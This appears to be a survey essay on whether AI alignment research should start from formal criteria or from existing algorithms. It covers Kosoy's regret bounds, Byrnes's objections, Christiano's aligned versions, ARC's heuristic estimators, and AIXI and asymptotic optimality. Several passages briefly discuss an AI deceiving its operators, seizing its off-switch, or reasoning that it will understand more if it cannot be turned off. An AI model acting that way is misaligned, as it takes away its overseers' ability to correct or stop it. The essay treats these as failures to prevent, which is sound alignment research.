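Hex is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. It can't end in a draw. Around 1949, John Nash proved that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as though playing second. The extra stone never hurts, so both players would have a winning strategy, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show which moves are good, and nobody knows a practical way to play perfectly on large boards.

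Impossibility results can be just as general. Recent work treats alignment as a problem of getting several agents to agree, and derives the minimum resources this requires, without assuming neural networks or any other specific algorithm.

A safety guarantee is different because it concerns a system that someone will run. Knowing that a safe policy exists doesn't help the builders if they can't find it. They need a theorem about the procedure they will actually use, so the claim is correct for this purpose.

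The procedure's results alone are also not enough, because of a well-known limit on statistical guarantees that Taylor mentions. If a system's new cases come from the same source as its training data, its performance in training can be good evidence of how it will perform later. If the new cases are recognisably different, the data can't provide the same guarantee. Suppose two systems give identical answers about every photograph taken in daylight, but only one gives sensible answers about photographs taken at night. No test on daylight photographs can distinguish them. A guarantee about night-time photographs would require further information about how the systems work or how the two kinds of photograph are related.

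Deep learning shows that people can have both a criterion and an algorithm and still be unable to prove that the algorithm meets the criterion. Kosoy says that theorists can't prove much about Q-learning with deep neural networks because they understand deep learning so poorly. She believes that deep reinforcement learning satisfies a bound on Bayesian regret, as ordinary Q-learning does, though nobody knows how to describe the right prior or how fast regret falls. As a lead, she cites a result by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that three-layer networks can learn to match anything a similar network could express, provided the similar network's activation functions (the simple functions that its units apply) are smooth enough.

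This is some of the best evidence for the critics. The regret criterion was already clear, but to apply it, theorists had to study networks that others had built for practical reasons.

### Byrnes and Kosoy on regret proofs

Byrnes argues that the proofs will get harder as AI systems become more capable. Ordinary regret proofs don't explicitly cover the failures that worry AI safety researchers, such as a system deceiving its operators or taking control of its own off-switch. Kosoy's approach seems to handle these failures indirectly: if seizing the off-switch leads to a bad score, and a theorem limits how bad the score can be, then the system won't seize it. Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy. He can't point to a mistake, but he suspects that the argument obscures the hard part of the problem.

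He tested his suspicion on one of Kosoy's proposals from 2021. It is meant to satisfy what she calls the Hippocratic principle, the requirement that an AI should not be expected, under the user's own beliefs, to make things worse than if the user carried on alone.

In the proposed algorithm, the user and the AI share a keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the user act. The user regularly reports the chances of succeeding or failing over the next hour, day and so on. The AI learns what the user tends to do and how various actions turn out. Suppose the user correctly reports a 1 percent chance of disaster in the next hour. The AI can then draw five courses of action at random from its model of what the user might do, and follow the one it predicts the user will be most pleased with later. Each has at most a 1 percent chance of disaster, so the overall chance is at most about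 5 percent even if the AI always picks the worst of the five. The AI will usually do much better than the user, and it takes over only when it can show that this benefit outweighs the extra risk.

These figures assume that the AI's model of the user is accurate. The full proof allows for a limited amount of error.

Byrnes accepts that the system is safe if its predictions are good enough, but he questions how it could make them. If the user is writing about AI safety and is about to type an original idea, the AI has to judge where the idea will lead. To do this better than the user, it must already have had the idea and worked through the consequences. Byrnes doubts that a system could do this just by adjusting the probabilities on a list of hypotheses. He thinks it would need to explore ideas the way a player explores a video game, with rewards for thoughts that improve its understanding.

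A system like this has a goal, even if it is only to understand some subject better. It might work out that it will understand more if nobody can turn it off. Developers would therefore face the off-switch problem while building the part that makes predictions, before they could use those predictions safely.

His argument about proofs follows from this. Suppose a type of learner performs badly unless it has a feature that keeps its goals stable as its concepts change. Nobody can prove a good regret bound for all learners of that type, because the bound is false for those without the feature. To prove a correct theorem, a theorist has to assume the feature and explain what it does. The theorist therefore has to deal with unstable goals, even though they are not part of the regret criterion.

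Byrnes's logic is sound, but "regret must be small" can still be the right criterion, and someone can state it before anyone knows about the special feature. The argument shows that proving a learner meets a criterion may be most of the work, and that people can't write the proof until they know what kind of learner they have.

Kosoy replied on several points:

- She does use strange failures when she develops her theory. She often checks how an approach would handle one of them, to see whether she has accidentally assumed the problem away.
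- A general guarantee need not list every possible failure, just as a proof in cryptography need not list every attack. She doesn't think this makes the work too easy.
- The possibility that a system will pursue the wrong goal does appear in her framework, as hypotheses in the prior that are themselves dangerous. Such a hypothesis might predict well for a long time and then make a false prediction that leads to harm.
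- She agreed that a capable learner needs something like rewarded thinking. She was trying to formalise this with an agent that can run programs on a computer, and didn't see it as a reason to give up her approach.

She also rejected his description of her as having a particular class of algorithms in mind, and said she was thinking about a particular class of desiderata instead.

The replies answer the objection that her theory can't account for these failures, but they don't show that she can prove the bounds she wants for a learner of the kind Byrnes describes. He may be wrong that such learners are necessary, but if he is right, the guarantee can't be proved until there is a formal account of rewarded thinking.

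Byrnes didn't think the order of work was the main cause of his disagreement with Kosoy. A researcher who starts with an algorithm and proves that it has some good property can then call that property a desideratum, which is where Kosoy started. Someone who starts with desiderata usually has some algorithms and failures in mind, because these help in choosing requirements strong enough to be useful and weak enough to satisfy. Byrnes still expected the two approaches to produce very different proofs.

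### Choosing algorithms that people can analyse

If what people can prove depends on the algorithm, they could choose a different one. A commenter in a later online discussion argued for this, and doubted that anyone could prove a large neural network safe by analysing the 175 billion numbers inside it. Mathematicians can struggle to prove things about even very simple procedures. One such procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has managed to prove it. The commenter proposed using only methods that never produce systems containing problems of this kind.

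Kosoy also hopes to replace existing methods. She would like people eventually to build superintelligent AI on computational superimitation, a scheme from her own group, or on something developed from it. She says this should wait until the theory is much more advanced and researchers have thoroughly validated the assumptions. She was responding to a critic who feared that very few people understood the assumptions well enough to question them.

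A person can accept that theorems depend on algorithms and still see no reason to start with the algorithms companies use. Justifying that starting point requires a further argument about competition, which Christiano provides.

### Christiano's search for aligned versions

Safety researchers are a small minority of AI researchers, so they are unlikely to discover the most powerful methods. If they work only with methods they find easy to analyse, other developers may build something much more capable that nobody knows how to align. Christiano therefore wanted a way to build aligned systems from whatever methods the field produces, without losing much capability.

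Christiano first described this as a transformation from any AI to an aligned AI that would take a fixed amount of extra work. Dai asked him to be more explicit, and said that if he meant this literally, there was obviously no such transformation. Christiano then gave a narrower version. For a particular research programme, such as training larger and larger neural networks, he wanted a general recipe for using the programme's hardware, types of model and training methods to produce a benign AI that can compete with the programme's own. By "benign", he meant not actively trying to bring about something bad. The extra effort should grow more slowly than the effort put into the programme. If it grew with the square root, for instance, a programme of 100 person-years would need 10 more, and one of 10,000 would need 100 more, so the extra effort would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent of the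 programme's.

Taylor explains the search using the example of a system that is capable because gradient descent found settings that score well on some measure of competence. Researchers should look for a system that is capable for the same reason, but with a measure that also includes alignment. If they can't find one, they should look for a fundamental reason why it is impossible. A clear obstacle would show them which part of the goal to relax, and could help persuade developers to cooperate in avoiding a dangerous method. Christiano already had a possible obstacle in mind, an AI that builds a model of how people judge translations and then searches for the translation the model rates highest. He thought such an AI might be impossible to align without making it less capable, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible too.

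Dai also raised the problem that researchers might have a recipe for method A and another for method B, but none for a powerful system that combines the two. Christiano proposed getting A working, then B, then the combination, guided by guesses about what developers would use. He admitted that the plan had little chance of success "without new abstractions", so he still has to look for new concepts even though he starts from existing algorithms.

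### Whether "aligned version" needs a definition

A commenter on Taylor's post called the choice between messy and principled AI a false dichotomy, because either kind would be acceptable if people could prove the right things about it. In the commenter's view, researchers could say they had solved alignment only if they had a mathematical theory that defines aligned AI and a proof that some specific algorithm fits the definition. The commenter might accept a precise conjecture with a lot of evidence behind it instead of a proof, but did not want to settle for less.

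Another participant credited Kosoy with pointing out that nobody yet knew what an "aligned version" of an algorithm was. If so, researchers trying to produce one couldn't tell whether they were succeeding until it was too late.

Taylor replied that a failure to make the idea precise would be obvious. Before then, researchers could measure progress by whether they were formalising and solving the problem in increasingly complex toy environments. She treats a precise definition as part of the result and does not require one at the start.

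Christiano went further and disputed that people always need such a theory. He argued that they worry about advanced AI for particular reasons, and would have no cause for concern about a system to which none of those reasons applied. He agreed that the possibility of deception makes some informal arguments unreliable, but not all of them. He thought a careful analysis could track what a system is optimising and rule out that it is optimising for a false impression of safety.

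A commenter then asked whether Christiano could imagine having this confidence without a mathematical theory. He said he could, and gave the example of a system that people expect to be intelligent only to the extent that it imitates an intelligent person. The commenter objected that this system would be no more than human, and that a learned imitation might subtly distort the person's values. Christiano conceded that nobody yet knew how to build such a system, let alone one that could compete with the best reinforcement learning.

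His example does show that people can sometimes replace a difficult definition with an easier one. They need not define good values if they can choose a person they trust and say how closely the system must imitate that person. But the objection about distorted values applies to an imprecise standard of imitation. Someone would still have to decide which differences between the system and the person matter, and a criterion for deciding this would be useful before the system existed.

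Taylor came to think that agent foundations research and Christiano's methods could support each other. She distinguished tasks where people can score an answer with less than about two weeks of work from tasks where they have no such check. Training can use the scores from the first kind, but a system also needs rules of reasoning that carry over to the second. If agent foundations researchers found an algorithm for discovering such rules, even one far too slow to run, Christiano's methods might make it practical. She hoped this would work but described her picture of it as vague.

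### Heuristic estimators

Christiano later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). He has described its daily work as trying a range of approaches to a problem, seeing why they fail, and using the failures to understand the problem better. Some of this work stated formal conditions for a kind of algorithm that nobody had, an approach one might have expected him to avoid.

In 2022, Christiano and two colleagues proposed the idea of a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, the guess can change when someone offers a new argument. The estimator presumes that two quantities are unrelated until it is given a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a program multiplies X by Y, each of which equals 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The default estimate for the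 average product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If someone points out that X and Y are always equal, the estimate should rise to 0.5.

The researchers listed properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and it should never contradict a proof it has been given. No existing candidate had all the properties they wanted, and they left open whether any estimator could accept good arguments without also accepting misleading ones.

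In 2025, ARC put forward a more exact conjecture about explanations. Consider a reversible circuit, which turns each string of 30 binary digits into a different string of 30. About a million of the possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit is random, roughly one in 1,024 of these, or about 1,000, should give an output that also ends in ten zeros. A circuit for which this never happens would be an extremely unlikely coincidence, unless its structure explains it. The conjecture, stated for strings of any length, is that every such circuit has a reasonably short explanation, and that a single fast algorithm can check all these explanations. The algorithm must also reject every proposed explanation for at least 99 percent of random circuits, which prevents it from accepting everything.

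This checker's task is easy to understand, but nobody has found a checker that can do it. ARC then turned to a target closer to practice: estimating a neural network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Researchers can state this target before they know a method that meets it, but ARC chose it with an existing kind of algorithm in mind.

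## Exact criteria that ignore the cost of computing

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) contains the best-known attempt to define rational agency without regard to any algorithm. They began with the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

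Here π is the agent's policy and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Suppose a specialist earns the full reward of 1 in an environment that takes 20 bits to describe, and nothing in any other. Its score is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A simple learner that earns 0.5 in a 5-bit environment gets about 0.016 from that environment alone. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, which can only play chess, below a program that keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation.

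The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. Legg and Hutter accept that the principle can lead to disaster. They describe a questioner who offers a player $10 notes one at a time, and the player keeps each note by saying "yes". After twelve notes, "yes" is the intelligent answer to the next offer, but the questioner shoots any player who says "yes" to the thirteenth.

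Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain. They also compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though nobody can test for every regularity, because someone could build a regular sequence that passed any fixed list of tests. This is a good argument for keeping efficiency out of a definition used to judge agents, but a weaker one if the definition is supposed to help people build them.

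### AIXI and why no program can carry it out

AIXI, Hutter's model agent, is the policy with the highest universal intelligence. It uses the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its prior and updates them by Bayes' rule. It then searches possible futures much as minimax does, but averages over the environment's responses instead of assuming the worst one. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

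No program can calculate K(μ) for every environment μ. To confirm that a program is the shortest, we would have to know which shorter programs never finish, and Turing showed that there is no general way to find out. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can calculate AIXI's actions either, even without calculating K(μ).

Suppose there were such a program. An environment could then run a copy of it to compute AIXI's next action. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes that action, and a reward of 1 in every later round once the agent does anything else. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the reward it expects from continuing falls almost to 0. But the environment is computable, so AIXI gave it some probability at the start, say one in a million, and every observation since has been consistent with it. The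 expected reward from doing something else is therefore at least a millionth. Eventually AIXI expects less than that from continuing. Its best action is then one that it does not take, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

A program that keeps revising its answer can eventually get some uncomputable problems right. For example, it can check whether another program ever stops by running it, answering "no" for now, and switching to "yes" if it stops. The answer is right in the end, although nobody can tell when a "no" is final. Theorists call such problems limit computable. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to guide practical research. For some universal machines, AIXI is not limit computable when it looks ahead without limit, even if small errors are allowed.

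Part of the trouble came from the original formula, which counted rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and then no further reward in an environment that continues forever. The formula ranks the second action higher. The definition was exact but did not capture what its author meant, and people could find the fault without running anything. With a corrected formula and a small allowance for error, Leike and Hutter obtained a version that is limit computable.

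### A prior that AIXI never unlearns

A program's length depends on its language or, more exactly, on the universal machine that runs it. This matters little for prediction. Someone who predicts a computable sequence using these weights makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

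In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI has no such protection. Unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer whatever it guessed, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy, such as "always pull the left arm" in the game where the left arm pays with probability 0.5 and the right arm with probability 0.6. Now imagine a punishing environment that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior predicts until the agent departs from the policy, and then pays nothing for ever. There is a universal machine whose prior favours the punishing environment over the ordinary prior by 100 to 1. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's expectations, once it knows how often the left arm pays, are as follows:

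| Next action | If the punishing environment is real (probability 0.99) | If the ordinary prior is right (probability 0.01) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull left, as the policy requires | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pull right | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.01 |

The agent pulls the left arm and sees exactly what both hypotheses predicted, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 however many rounds it plays. It would try the right arm only if it came to expect less than about 0.01 from the left. It therefore loses 0.1 per round forever, as a device jammed on the left arm would, even though it predicts the payments it receives as well as possible.

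The same thing can happen in tasks that look easy. If an agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and its dogma is a policy that gets only every third digit right, it will average one third per digit, while random guessing would average one half. The threat does not work if the agent maximises only its next reward, because endless punishment then counts for no more than a single bad round.

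These priors also undermine the measure of intelligence. AIXI can score almost as low as any agent could if its prior comes from one universal machine and the weights in the formula come from another. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some machine gives that policy almost the highest possible score. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, some machine makes every policy equally good. Each of that machine's programs begins with random digits that scramble the agent's actions, so every action is equally likely to bring about any particular result.

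Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. To do better than policy A in any environment, policy B must choose differently from A after some history. A short program can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 for ever to an agent that makes A's choice and 0 for ever to one that makes B's. This program is one of the computable environments, and A does better in it, so B does not do at least as well as A in every environment.

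Strange machines like this one are hard to rule out because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, though Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. One idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short translating program. The dogmatic machine in the example above can meet this requirement. It needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the standard machine, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the dogma is simple, as "always pull left" is. Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine.

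### Asking only for success in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed criteria that do not depend on the prior. At any moment an agent has a shortfall, the difference between the discounted reward it could expect from then on under the best policy and the reward it can expect under its own. An asymptotically optimal agent's shortfall goes to zero in every environment of a given class. There are several versions of this condition:

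| Version | What has to go to zero | An agent that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average shortfall so far, with probability 1 | BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent |
| In mean | The expected shortfall at the current moment | Thompson sampling |
| Strong | The shortfall itself, with probability 1 | Inq, a more inquisitive relative of BayesExp |

Suppose one arm always pays 1 and another never pays, and an agent pulls the bad arm only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes ten mistakes in the first thousand rounds and only twenty in the first million, so it is weakly optimal. It isn't strongly optimal, because it never stops making mistakes.

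Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is even weakly optimal in all computable environments, which refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI was.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) showed that a small change to the Bayesian agent, using Thompson sampling, is enough for optimality in mean. Thompson sampling is the posterior sampling method described earlier, but without restarts, so the agent acts on each environment it draws for a while instead of for an episode. In the game with the dogmatic prior, the probability of the true environment never shrinks to zero. If it stays above 0.001, the agent draws that environment at least once in every thousand draws on average. It therefore eventually pulls the right arm, and the first reward from that arm rules out the punishing environment. If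 the agent can also recover from its mistakes and looks ahead in a suitable way, its average regret goes to zero.

The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and an agent can lose a lot of reward in the meantime. Suppose there are 1,001 arms, of which the first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent that discounts the future by 5 percent a round settles for the first arm and falls 10 short of the maximum total reward over 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and falls about 500 short. It then takes about 50,000 rounds to catch up with the Bayesian agent.

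Asymptotic optimality also gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. The shortfall compares policies from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has ruined its prospects counts as optimal, because nothing it could do would help. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case there is something valuable inside.

The strong version makes this worse. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy could be strongly optimal, and for some years nobody knew whether a randomised one could be. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that one can, using an agent called Inq that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq's prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so its chance of exploring goes to zero. The proof assumes that Inq does not look further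 and further ahead over time.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), also by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, shows that a strongly optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, assuming that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward for ever. Such an agent must keep trying everything, so any given event, including its own destruction, either happens or becomes something the agent can no longer bring about. Even small risks add up: an agent that takes a 1 percent risk of destruction 1,000 times has about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving. Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest criterion, that an agent should eventually do at least as well as a mentor who explores on its behalf, and describe an agent that meets it.

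### What computable versions keep

For any margin of error, some computable policy scores within that margin of AIXI. If rewards are discounted by 5 percent a round, the rounds after the 90th account for less than 1 percent of the maximum total reward. An agent that followed a table of AIXI's actions for the first 90 rounds would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI, whatever it did afterwards. If the environment can respond in two ways each round, the table has about 10^27 entries. The larger problem is that no general method exists for filling it in.

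Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a length l and gives each a limited time t to choose an action. Its running time still doubles with every extra bit of l. The choice of prior also remains a problem, since *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one that stops AIXItl from taking any action. Monte Carlo AIXI, from 2011, is much more practical. It uses a small class of models that predict the next observation from recent ones, and it samples possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man, but any guarantee it keeps applies only to environments its models can represent.

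The intelligence measure also has a practical version. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, testing an agent in each and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, developed a test from the definition. Its scores are estimates and, like the original measure, depend on the choice of machine.

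### Universal agents inside their environment

AIXI treats its environment as something separate from itself that it affects only through its actions. Real agents share their world with other agents, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why this is a problem for AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than any environment it considers. If its environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is therefore not among its hypotheses, and realizability fails.

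Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct remedy, an agent that predicts its own actions and observations together as one sequence. They test it in perhaps the simplest environment, where the reward equals the action, either 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule. Rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem in every deterministic environment, but nobody knows whether it helps when the environment is random. They also assume that an adversary picks the actions, so it is unclear whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the problem.

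Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about an approach from MIRI, which gives the agent and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the device. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the device answers at random. An agent with this device can include others like itself among its hypotheses. A version of the oracle is limit-computable, so a computer can approximate the agent by running for longer and longer. This is a better result than anyone has proved for AIXI. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would deal with improving its own program.

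### How much AIXI specifies

AIXI fully meets only the first of the four senses of "clearly specified". It is exact once someone has chosen a universal machine, a way of discounting and a rule for breaking ties. A policy that satisfies it exists as a mathematical object, but nothing can satisfy it with practical resources. Whether it captures what people mean by intelligence depends on which universal machine is chosen, and there is no accepted criterion for choosing one. The formula therefore leaves open Dai's question of what priors ought to be.

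People who favour starting with theory can fairly say that exactness was useful, because it let researchers prove that AIXI had serious faults they might not have noticed in an informal description. It also led to new agents. Lattimore and Hutter defined strong asymptotic optimality in 2011, and Inq, an agent that meets this criterion, followed in 2019. Supporters of the theory-first view would expect the criterion to come before the agent, as it did here, although Inq in its general form is not computable either. Cohen and colleagues say that its exploration method is tractable in simpler classes of environment, and they tested it in small grid-worlds.

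Critics can reply that the exact definition gave builders little reliable guidance, which supports Dewey's doubts about AIXI as a precedent. Pareto optimality turned out to exclude nothing, and maximal intelligence to depend on an arbitrary choice. Ignoring computational limits also made AIXI too powerful to appear in its own hypotheses, which favours Kosoy's decision to include those limits from the start.

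Most of these failures come from asking one agent to cope with all computable environments, so they do not show that every criterion stated in advance will be empty or arbitrary. Leike and Hutter point out that the dogmatic prior stops being a problem in environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can always return to any state, provided that it looks further and further ahead. A Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal under these conditions.

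## Criteria that can be met with limited computing

For games with a few arms, theorists have a strict criterion, an algorithm that meets it with little computing, and a proof that no algorithm can do much better. Suppose there are A arms, each gives a reward between 0 and 1, and no arm's average reward changes over time. An agent that always pulls the arm with the best average so far can fail badly. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of one arm that always gives 0.5 and another that gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. If the agent tries each arm once, there is a 25 percent chance that the better arm gives 0. The agent then never pulls that arm again, and loses an average of 0.25 per round compared with pulling it.

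The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) avoids this. For each arm, the agent works out a range that very probably contains the arm's true average. The range is centred on the arm's average payment so far, and it extends in each direction by

√(2 ln(2AT²/δ) / n)

Here T is the number of rounds, n is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one range will be wrong. The agent always pulls the arm whose range has the highest upper end.

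The proof is short. If each range contains its arm's true average, the best arm's average is no higher than the top of its range, which is no higher than the top of the pulled arm's range. The pulled arm's average is no lower than the bottom of its own range, so the agent loses at most the width of that range in that round. Each pull narrows the range, so the agent can't keep making large mistakes. Summing the widths over all rounds bounds the regret by √(AT ln(AT/δ)), up to a constant factor.

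With two arms that pay with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the agent can pull the worse arm only while that arm's range is at least 0.1 wide, so it does this at most about 27,000 times. Its regret is then at most about 2,700, or 0.0027 per round. The agent does not need to know in advance how far apart the two probabilities are, and it only has to update a few numbers each round.

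Foster and Rakhlin also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least about √(AT) on some set of arms. Over a million rounds, an agent can hardly tell apart two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.001, and losing 0.001 on each wrong pull may add up to a loss of hundreds. The best guarantee for an algorithm that tries every arm equally and then commits to one is much weaker, and grows as A^(1/3)T^(2/3). For two arms and a million rounds, √(AT) is about 1,400 and A^(1/3)T^(2/3) is about 12,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

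As Foster and Rakhlin point out, a theorist needs an algorithm to prove an upper limit on regret, but has to reason about all algorithms to prove a lower one. So the claim that what people can prove depends on the available algorithms applies only to upper limits, and even there it has exceptions. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) note that under mild conditions, the lowest regret an agent can guarantee in every world equals the lowest it can achieve on average under the least favourable prior. A theorist who finds a good algorithm for each prior can therefore conclude that a single algorithm does well in every world, without knowing what it is, as in Nash's proof about Hex.

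### Traps and an adviser

These results depend on the agent being able to go back to an arm. As in the earlier game with a fatal arm, a trap can make vanishing average regret impossible. Suppose the agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to no reward in any later round. If it chooses the left door with probability p, its average regret is 1 − p in one world and p in the other, so however much computing power it has, its average regret is at least 0.5 in one of them.

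*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways around this problem. Some theorists assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and do not count damage from earlier episodes against the agent. Algorithms that achieve low regret under the second approach, in a broad enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Neither approach is acceptable for surgery or for controlling a spaceship, unless a simulation is accurate enough to train the agent safely.

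Kosoy's solution is to let the agent ask an adviser to act in its place. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-run value and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action, but it does not have to be good at the task. The agent's hypotheses cover both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves.

In the game with two doors, for all the agent knows, either door could be fatal, so it asks the adviser to choose. If the adviser goes left, the agent can discard the hypothesis that the left door is fatal, because a safe adviser would never choose a fatal door. The agent needs only this one request to be able to meet the criterion.

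The general algorithm adds a safety check to posterior sampling. Before each action, the agent checks every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If the adviser would never take that action under at least one of them, the agent delegates to the adviser. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability becomes too low.

To meet the criterion, the agent has to learn to do better than its adviser rather than always delegate. Every arm in an ordinary bandit game is safe, so an adviser who pulls arms at random qualifies. An agent that always delegated to this adviser would have regret that grows in proportion to time.

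Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than h^(3/4) and the number of delegations no faster than h^(1/4), where h is roughly the number of future rounds the agent cares about. When h is 100 million, these powers are 1,000,000 and 100, so average regret is about 0.01, ignoring constants. But the constants are large, and the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, and the bound is uninformative until h is above 10^12, even if all the other factors equal 1. The theorem also covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

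Kosoy started with a criterion that no agent could meet unaided, then looked for the help an agent would need to meet it. Desiderata-first research is meant to work this way, although she also relied on an existing algorithm.

### When there is enough data but not enough computing power

An agent can have all the evidence it needs and still be unable to use it. Suppose that in each round an agent sees 100 random binary digits and then chooses between two arms. The better arm depends on a secret set of positions among the digits. The left arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if the number of 1s in those positions is even, and with probability 0.1 if it is odd. The right arm's probabilities are reversed. An agent that knows the secret set averages 0.9 per round, and one that guesses averages 0.5. Computer scientists call the underlying problem parity with noise.

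About 1,000 rounds of data are enough to identify the set. The correct set agrees with roughly 900 of the outcomes, while any given wrong set agrees with about 500. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible sets, but the chance that a given wrong one agrees with 800 or more outcomes is below 10^−78, so almost certainly no wrong set does. An agent with unlimited computing power would therefore have almost no regret after the first thousand rounds. But checking the sets one at a time, at a billion per second, would take about 40 trillion years.

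The problem would be easy without noise, because each outcome would give the agent an equation, and a computer can solve 100 such equations almost instantly. With noise, some of the equations are wrong, and solving them involves adding them together, which combines their errors. If each equation has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the sum of two has an 18 percent chance, and the sum of 20 has a chance of more than 49 percent, which makes it almost useless.

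In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman gave a method that is somewhat faster than checking every set. It uses far more examples than are needed to determine the answer, so that it can add only a few equations at a time. For n digits and a fixed level of noise, its running time is 2^(O(n/log n)), or 2 to the power of some constant times n/log n. This is still the best known form. Ignoring the constant, going from 1,000 to 2,000 digits raises the running time from about 2^100 to about 2^182.

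A new algorithm can change which guarantees people are able to prove. Theorists already knew that methods which use examples only to estimate averages cannot learn parity efficiently. Still, these methods could learn every problem that people knew how to learn efficiently despite noise, until Blum and colleagues found an algorithm for the first exception, a version of parity in which only a small number of the digits matter. Nobody has proved that a polynomial-time method for the full noisy parity problem is impossible, so people may just not have found the right algorithm.

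For other learning problems, there is strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers environments where the result of each action is certain and the total reward from playing perfectly after any move is a weighted sum of a few known features. A polynomial number of tries gives an agent enough information to play well, but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to do so unless NP = RP. That would mean randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof turns a logical puzzle with at most one solution into an environment of this kind, so a fast learning algorithm would also solve the puzzle quickly. Kane, Lovett and colleagues used a stronger conjecture in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function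 Approximation* (2023) to show that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features and the length of the task.

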